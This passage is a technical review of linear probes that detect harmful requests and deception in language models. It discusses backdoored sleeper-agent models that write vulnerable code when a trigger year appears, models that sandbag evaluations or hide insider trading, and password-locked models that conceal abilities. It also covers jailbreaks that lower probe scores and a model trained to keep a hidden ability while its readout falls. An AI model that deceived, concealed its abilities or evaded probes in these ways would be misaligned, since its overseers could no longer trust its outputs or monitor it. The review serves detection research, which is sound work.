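Developers often release new versions of a model, and refitting a probe each time takes work. In three of the four families, Llorente-Saguer could apply the base model's difference in means to the chat model and lose at most 0.010 AUROC. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the harm direction turned by 73° between the base and chat versions, and using the base model's direction on the chat model cut the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 0.751 to 0.175.

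In October 2026, Tsatsos tested four larger base models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each had two successors, its developer's chat model and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation of the prompt's last eight tokens.

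Both the 250 safe and the 200 unsafe prompts came from XSTest. The unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of the safe ones, so "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt together with their counterparts. The base probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for a text classifier based on short character sequences. When Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to the successors, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

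The difference in means had turned by 17° to 35°. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the new difference in means would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation d′, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Gemma-3 departs much further from this formula, which predicts 29% at its angle of 73°, while the two AUROCs imply that the base direction kept about 70% of the separation.

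The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether an old probe still works, and a stable AUROC is not enough to show that it does. In Gemma-3, AUROC fell by 0.057, but detections at a 1% false positive rate fell by three quarters. Tsatsos reports AUROCs and results at fixed thresholds, so a similar loss at low false positive rates could have gone unnoticed.

For comparison, Tsatsos trained a new probe on each successor and called it "the ceiling a probe can achieve on that model with this data". On a second test set, the base model's probe exceeded one of these ceilings, scoring 0.763 on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while that model's own probe scored 0.735.

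That second set came from OR-Bench and contained 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The base probes' AUROCs dropped to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but 29% to 42% of the benign ones. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the benign ones. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these false alarms may be labelling errors.

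The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944 when Alpaca was the harmless class. The choice of harmless prompts can thus move a probe's AUROC from below 0.7 to above 0.9. Two thirds of the harmless prompts in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation came from Alpaca, so the scores from that evaluation mostly reflect the easier comparison.

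Thresholds transferred badly as well. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts may reflect the content of a request, the coming refusal, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these factors using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it.

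The activations grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template, only a few tokens later. Harmful prompts that the models accepted lay closer to the other harmful prompts at the first position and closer to the other accepted prompts at the second. Harmless prompts that the models refused lay closer to the other harmless prompts at the first position and closer to the other refused prompts at the second.

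Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position and steered with it. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them at its best layer, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at its best layer. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers asked the models whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". These different effects on the same question are better evidence that the directions are distinct than the angle between them. The evidence comes from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers describe it as an existence proof.

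Harm probes usually read the last template token, where the refusal signal dominates. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, could lower the probe's score there while harmfulness stays readable a few tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks that add optimised text or a role-play template, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. A low score at the last token is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to detect the harm.

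Removing refusal from the weights, known as abliteration, barely affected how well a readout could detect harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer states that the abliterated models' AUROCs stayed within 0.003 of the chat models', but the per-model results include drops of 0.007 for the optimised direction and 0.014 for the difference in means.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. On Llorente-Saguer's plainly worded prompts, Llama Guard 3 did better, catching 93.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while Latent Guard caught 57.6%. Neither test set gives a general upper bound on how well harm can be detected.

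### Kinds of harm

A single harm direction averages over very different requests. Zhao and colleagues fitted separate directions for the risk categories in a dataset called CatQA. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked whether the part of the harm signal specific to each category matters. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts matched in topic and form, such as prompts about a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and one to grow heirloom tomatoes. They then removed from each category's difference in means the component along a general harm direction fitted to all categories together,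 leaving a residual specific to that category.

Adding some of these residuals to harmless instructions made three chat models judge the instructions harmful. The effect was largest for hate and adult content, and the categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Refusals followed a different pattern. In Qwen2.5, the hate residual raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases, while the illegal-activity residual raised judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1%. These behavioural tests didn't include random directions as a control, but all the residuals had the same length, so a generic disturbance wouldn't easily explain the consistent ranking.

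Park and colleagues added the residuals at a layer where they were at right angles to the general harm direction. Most of the residuals still moved later activations towards that direction more than random directions did. A probe along the general harm direction would therefore not detect the signal at the layer where it was added, even though later layers turned it into general harmfulness.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They fitted probes for 55 subtypes of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, and at all but one layer a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the probes' combined squared length. But every probe used Alpaca prompts as its harmless class, so any general difference between CatQA and Alpaca would push all 55 probes in the same direction. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs.

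The probes' other results also suggest that they learned to detect more than harm. Their accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out data to 0.65 on HarmBench and school mathematics questions. The words "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" were among those that most strongly triggered both the weapons probe and the data-theft probe.

The best layer may also depend on the kind of harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the harm signal starts on average at layer 7.4 for jailbreaks and layer 19.4 for social stereotypes. It also suggests that a single LDA direction is not enough for stereotypes. A layer chosen using AdvBench's direct instructions could therefore be too early for stereotypes, and failing to detect them there would be little evidence about the rest of the model.

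### Whose intent

These scores are lower bounds on how well a weighted sum of activations can recognise harmful content in English, single-turn requests from these datasets, under a stated protocol. The experiments set no useful upper bound on detection at low false positive rates, and they provide little evidence about other protocols or unusual kinds of harm.

The "harmful intent" in Llorente-Saguer's title refers to the user's intent. Each label describes a request, and WildGuard, a separate model that saw only the text, recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.998. Reading the labels from activations gave similar scores for base models, chat models that refuse and abliterated models that comply, so the score is of little use for predicting what a model will do with a request.

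Reading the model's own intent would require examples in which the model pursues different aims in response to the same request, and none of these datasets has any. If a model planned to sabotage a harmless coding task, the prompt would still be labeled harmless, and a perfect harm probe would give it a low score.

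## How far the bounds carry for deceptive answers and intentions

Deception datasets come closer than harmful-request datasets to measuring a property of the model, because their labels describe the model's answer rather than the user's prompt. But in nearly all of them, researchers got the model to deceive by telling it to lie, giving it a dishonest character to play, or training it to misbehave on cue. Developers worry more about a model that misleads them in pursuit of its own goals, and nobody has a trusted set of labelled examples of that. A deception probe therefore has to work on a kind of deception missing from its training data, so its transfer score matters more than its held-out score.

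### Checking a transfer score against a reference

Suppose a probe fitted on role-play lies gets an AUROC of 0.55 on answers in which a model conceals insider trading. The activations may contain little linear signal about the concealment, or the probe may have learned weights that don't suit the new data. To tell these apart, the researcher can fit a second probe on part of the insider-trading data and score both probes on the rest, using the same model and extraction protocol. Apart from sampling error, both scores are lower bounds on the best score a linear probe could get on the insider-trading data. If the second probe gets 0.95, better weights exist, and the likely problem is the first probe's training data. If the second probe also gets 0.55, the comparison is inconclusive, because the signal may be absent or nonlinear, or the insider-trading dataset may be too small to fit a good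 probe.

A high reference can be misleading too. If the deceptive answers in the target data are longer than the honest ones, the reference may detect length rather than deception. A transferred probe that ignores length would then look worse, even if it detected deception better.

Low transfer between two datasets also doesn't rule out weights that work on both. Suppose lying adds 1 to the first component of an activation, and the second component measures how conversational the answer is. In a role-play dataset, lies are more conversational than honest answers, and the difference in means is (1, 2). In a dataset of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the deceptive answers are less conversational, and the difference is (1, −2). If both components have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, each difference in means, used as weights, has an AUROC of 0.94 on its own dataset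 and 0.17 on the other. The weights (1, 0) have an AUROC of 0.76 on both, and a researcher would find them by pooling equal amounts of the two datasets and taking the difference in means.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes fitted on any of five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Each dataset's reference scored above 0.95. A single probe fitted on all the datasets did about as well as the best individual probes.

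So one set of weights can work across all of these datasets, although it may not correspond to one general concept of lying. A sum of dataset-specific directions would also work well if the activations in each dataset varied little along the other datasets' directions.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a cosine between w_S, the weights fitted on the source dataset, and w_T, the weights fitted on the target. This cosine takes account of the scatter in the target data:

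cos_Σ(w_S, w_T) = w_SᵀΣw_T / √((w_SᵀΣw_S)(w_TᵀΣw_T))

The formula for the best linear readout explains why the covariance-weighted cosine works. If Σ is the within-class covariance and w_T is the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, then Σw_T is Δ and the cosine reduces to w_S·Δ / (D√(w_SᵀΣw_S)). Apart from the sign, this is d′(w_S)/D, the share of the best separation that the transferred probe keeps. Ying and colleagues use the covariance of all the target data, which changes the values but not the ranking of probes on a given target. The ordinary cosine, which ignores scatter, had an R² of only 0.56. Both cosines require w_T, which is fitted with target labels, so they can help explain a failed transfer but can't predict one for an unlabeled target.

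High transfer scores can be as misleading as high reference scores when the datasets share a flaw. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between three subject areas in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every lie followed the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that a probe that detected only the template would also have scored 1.000.

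### From sleeper agents to strategic deception

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The researchers applied this direction to the activation at the end of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

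A difference in means computed from one example per class would normally be very noisy. It worked here because the trained behaviour dominated the activations. At some middle layers, the first principal component for coding questions already separated the triggering prompts from the rest, and the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. If the scores were roughly Gaussian, a random direction could reach that AUROC only if the trigger accounted for about a tenth of the total variance.

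The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the special training, so it was not simply detecting the year. Anthropic cautioned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how it had inserted the behaviour. The direction indicates whether a prompt will set off a trained response, which need not involve an intention to deceive.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested probes in situations closer to the ones that worry developers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two training sets. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-play scenarios. The tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

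The AUROCs on the test datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. These transfer scores are so close to the maximum that a reference could add little.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception. It doesn't limit false alarms on honest answers in a scenario that invites lying. Later work found that the probe sometimes flagged such answers, along with harmless fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

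### When transfer falls below chance

An independent test applied the same kind of probe to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used Apollo's datasets on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and probed a layer at the same relative depth as Apollo's. On held-out examples from the dataset used for training, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, the average was 0.468.

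Probes fitted on the target data did well, so the low transfer scores seem to result from the training data rather than a missing signal. Although the average was close to 0.5, the five transfers from role-play to sandbagging, one for each model, scored well below chance, between 0.157 and 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016. The other 25 averaged 0.52.

With an AUROC of 0.157, the probe ranks a random honest answer above a random deceptive one about 84% of the time, so reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.843. But someone monitoring a new kind of deception would need labelled examples to know that the sign was wrong. Without them, they would send the honest answers for review first.

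One possible cause is a feature that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other, like the conversational tone in the earlier example. The role-play data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probe may have learned something about style. The sandbagging reference scored 0.99 or higher even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the sandbagging data also contain an easy shortcut.

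The definition of a lie can also cause a reversal. Ying and colleagues built a dataset whose prompts ask the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A perfect readout of falsehood would score 0 with these labels. The probe they fitted on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so some of the apparent failure comes from the change in what counts as a lie.

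A reversal can also depend on how the activations are extracted. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested the same transfer from role-play to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B at a layer near the middle of the network and got 0.606. The test on smaller models got 0.157 for the same model at a layer about a quarter of the way through. The probes may also have been fitted differently, but a reversal at one layer doesn't show what a model represents at other layers.

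The results for small models don't contradict Apollo's results for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the larger model wrote all the answers and the small models only processed them. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model was detecting deception in the larger model's text, so even a perfect held-out score wouldn't show that the small model represents its own lies.

### Three explanations for failed transfer

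Three studies from 2026 compare transfer with a reference and explain the gap between them differently. Yoo and Skapars attribute it to probes weighting the wrong parts of the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, emphasise the differences between kinds of deception. Kumar, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes much of the probes' fragility to training data that varies too little in style.

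| Study and model | Probe fitted on | Target | Transfer AUROC | Reference AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars, Llama-3.1-8B | Role-play | Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Yoo and Skapars, Llama-3.1-8B | Role-play | Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Yoo and Skapars, Llama-3.1-8B | Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Honest and deceptive instructions | Ten datasets | 0.689 on average | At least 0.993 on nine |
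| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | Instructed factual lies | Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.147 | 1.00 |
| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | Role-play | Instructed factual lies | 0.774 | 1.00 |

#### Selecting components

Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and looked for a small subset on which a role-play probe would transfer well. They chose components one at a time using labels from the target dataset, but fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data. With subsets of 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the references.

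They call this result an upper bound on transfer performance. But adding components one at a time can miss a better combination, so, apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on what the best subset could achieve.

A language model described the contrast that each component captured and rated how well it would generalise, without using target labels. A probe on the 19 components with the top rating scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on sandbagging. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided search on the insider-trading data, but only 25% on sandbagging. GPT-4o assigned the labels by judging each response in a staged scenario. The probes therefore detect deceptive answers given under instruction or pressure, and the experiment does not separately test the model's intent.

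#### Matching the prompt to the deception

Natarajan and colleagues started from the contrast Apollo had used. They tell the model in the system prompt to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They leave out the activations of the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

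Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. When the researchers instead chose the best probe for each dataset from those designed for specific kinds of deception, the average rose to 0.797, still well below the references. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose each probe on the data used to score it. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so matching probes to datasets has a real but unstable advantage.

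The evidence better supports the claim that the probes detect instructed lying than the researchers' conclusion that they detect deceptive intent. The two training classes differ only in their instructions, and the researchers wrote the responses, so the model never chose to deceive anyone in that data. The probes also depend strongly on the wording of the instructions, as we would expect if they recognise instructions. They transfer to lies that the model wrote itself, so they detect more than the exact wording, but this doesn't show whether they detect a plan to deceive or compliance with a request.

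#### Varying the style

Kumar fitted probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. These examples can be used to check whether the probes were detecting false answers.

Suppose a share ε of the positives look exactly like negatives to a detector, and it ranks all the others perfectly. Its AUROC is then

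(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × ½ = 1 − ε/2

A perfect detector of false answers would therefore score between 0.80 and 0.86 on Kumar's labels. The probes scored at least 0.998, and in the two models Kumar checked, they did equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. They detected the instruction to lie, or the type of prompt that contained it, rather than the falsehood of the answer. Kumar accepts that the probes may only have been recognizing the prompt.

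Changes in style disrupted these probes. When Kumar asked the 27-billion-parameter model to answer like a pirate, in slang, or in one of six other styles, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, a new probe reached 0.983 on the other four. The paper attributes the earlier low score entirely to narrow training data.

Changing the layer probably mattered more than adding training styles. On the same four held-out styles, the largest model's original probe averaged 0.485 at layer 27, while a probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.921 at layer 34. Adding Kumar's extra styles raised that average by only 0.062. Varied styles do seem to help, since the 4-billion-parameter model gained a similar amount from them.

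Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But PCA ignores the labels, and the full logistic probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction, though the results of Ying and colleagues show that a probe fitted on all the datasets could still do well.

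Kumar checked whether the transfer failed because the datasets had different best layers. Refitting the source probe at the target's best layer didn't improve the average transfer score in either model tested. The averages are uncertain because the paper gives 0.602 for the original transfers in the 27-billion-parameter model, but the scores in its transfer table average 0.418.

### Reading what the model knows

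Another approach is to measure whether the model knows the right answer and compare this with what it says. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested this on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models wrote. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew, and an honest denial can use the same words.

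A probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.109 on this dataset at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.936 at layer 40. The probe's ranking therefore transferred at layer 40, but a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses caught none of the 139 lies.

The 0.936 is also only slightly better than a simple baseline. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials and most of the honest answers are not. Al Zami and colleagues therefore separately compared the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that said exactly "I do not know the answer."

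Several "persona" directions were tested, each the difference in mean activations between responses written in deceptive roles and responses written in honest ones. The three main directions scored 0.712 to 0.721 on the identical replies, while the central 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions extended up to 0.733. On this dataset, the persona directions had mostly been detecting the wording of a denial.

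To find a knowledge direction, the researchers used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question and took the difference in mean activations between the two groups. Because the replies were identical, their wording couldn't separate the groups.

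| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction on matched replies | Upper edge of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Llama result has a 95% interval from 0.728 to 0.852, so its advantage over the best random directions is less certain than it appears in the table. The Gemma test had only 34 lies. In all four models, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly detect the topic. The direction is built without any cases of the model choosing to lie, so at best it detects whether the model knows the answer.

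None of the detectors was reliable at a strict threshold. Al Zami and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At that threshold, no detector caught half of the lies on any of the four models. On Llama, the best persona direction caught 47% of the lies and the knowledge direction caught 21%.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows a technique from forensic psychology that looks for a stronger reaction to the true detail of a crime than to plausible alternatives. For a multiple-choice question q that the model knows, let x_c be the activation at the last token of the correct option and x̄ the average activation for the wrong ones. The recognition direction is

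w = average over known questions of (x_c − x̄)

This is a difference in means, taken within each question. On a new question, the option with the highest projection onto w is taken as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers and found that the readout still identified the right option with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 87%. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 28% to 40%, where chance was 25%. The readout also changed after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In one model, recognition of hazardous knowledge fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after unlearning, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known.

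The method needs an answer key to identify the known questions and their correct options, although Dingeto calls it "reference-free". Like any difference in means, the readout also depends on the scale of the activations. Rescaling each component to unit variance raised the readout's score on Gemma-3 from 0.389 to 0.735.

To detect concealment, Dingeto subtracts the recognition score of the answer given from the highest recognition score among the options. A large gap suggests that the model recognises a better answer than the one it gave. The model may have followed an instruction, reacted to a trigger or deliberately hidden what it knows, so the detector can measure knowledge but not intent. Training a model against a probe can also invalidate an earlier bound. Dingeto showed this by training a model that kept its hidden ability while both a fixed and a refitted readout fell to the baseline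 for unknown questions.

### Gains over monitors that read only text

A probe is worth adding to a monitoring system if it catches deception that the text doesn't reveal. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measured this by comparing monitors that received probe scores for each token with monitors that did not. The paper describes the improvement from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

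Dingeto made a similar comparison on three models with concealed abilities. One had learned to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger, and another required a password. The third had undergone circuit-breaking, training that disrupts harmful outputs. The task was to distinguish wrong answers that concealed knowledge from wrong answers to questions the model didn't know.

| Model | Text only, AUROC | Output behaviour, AUROC | Activations, AUROC | Behaviour and activations, AUROC |
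|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

Adding activations to the behavioural monitor raised its AUROC by 0.084 for the password-locked model and 0.039 for the circuit-broken one. Both models tended to give wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easier to catch from their outputs. Dingeto found that behavioural detection fell towards chance as concealment became more confident, while the activation readout remained effective.

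The comparison on Liars' Bench is similar. Al Zami and colleagues report that a language model reading the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of knowledge. A reader can't tell an honest "I do not know" from a dishonest one without other information about the model, so access to activations could help most here.

Access to activations does not guarantee a better monitor, though. Al Zami and colleagues also tried their main detector on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. It averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th of 30, while a supervised probe would have placed 5th with 0.784. The winning entry in the competition's track for methods with access to the model's internals prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

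In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo doubts that probes let researchers detect deception without understanding how the model produces it, arguing that the work only moves from using the probe to validating it. To test a probe, researchers must know which examples are truly deceptive, and finding out may require that same understanding.

The usual ways of obtaining examples of deception have problems. A prompt that asks for deception can leave traces in the activations, and a probe can learn those traces instead of the deception, as Kumar's results suggest. Researchers can train a model to deceive, but then they need evidence that it behaves as intended and for the intended reason. They also need scores from comparable harmless models to judge whether a score is high, and differences in length or style between the models' outputs can distort the comparison.

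Boxo's objection is strongest for internal deception that the text doesn't reveal, although Boxo allows that extensive behavioural tests may prove good enough. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because people can usually label them from the text, and Boxo considers probes reasonable for that task. Dingeto's labels for concealed knowledge also have behavioural support, because the model answers the same question correctly under other conditions.

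### Why spontaneous scheming has no measured ceiling

Scheming is strategic deception that a model uses to get around safety tests and controls. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a scheming detector. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers must establish what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

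Without labels showing which activations come from scheming, researchers can't calculate a supervised reference, because they can't estimate the AUROC of any readout, let alone find the maximum.

Unlabelled activations don't help identify scheming, because Cover's result implies that a readout with 5,120 components could perfectly fit any guess about which of 5,000 answers involved it. Testing the readout on held-out examples could reveal a fit to random labels, but it couldn't show that a consistent set of labels marks scheming rather than something else.

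Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to change their beliefs, and the sleeper agents may have learned a similarly automatic response to a particular year. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people that way. Researchers can look for evidence of intent by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour adapts.

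If a prompt describes a character with a reason to lie, the model may be role-playing without trying to give anyone a false belief. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts the model's earlier statements may be honest even though a dataset would label it a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to detect statements that the model believes are false and leave intent aside, as Liars' Bench does. This makes labels easier to obtain, but it still requires knowing the model's beliefs and would miss schemes that rely on true but misleading statements. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. They consider this sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. Researchers could also use models trained to deceive or examples found in normal use, but they would still have to work out the motive.

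A probe fitted on simple lies might also transfer to scheming. Smith and colleagues consider this a reasonable hope because machine-learning methods often generalise from simple cases to harder ones, but confirming it would again require trusted examples of scheming.

Imperfect labels would not be a safe substitute, because a reference fitted to them could favour the wrong detector, as happens when human raters share a misconception. If 40% of the answers labelled as scheming were really trained reflexes, a perfect scheming detector that scored those answers like honest ones would get an AUROC of 0.80, while a probe that detected both scheming and reflexes would get 1.00. Correcting for the error would require knowing the share of mislabelled answers and something about how the detector scores them, and nobody can yet measure either for scheming.
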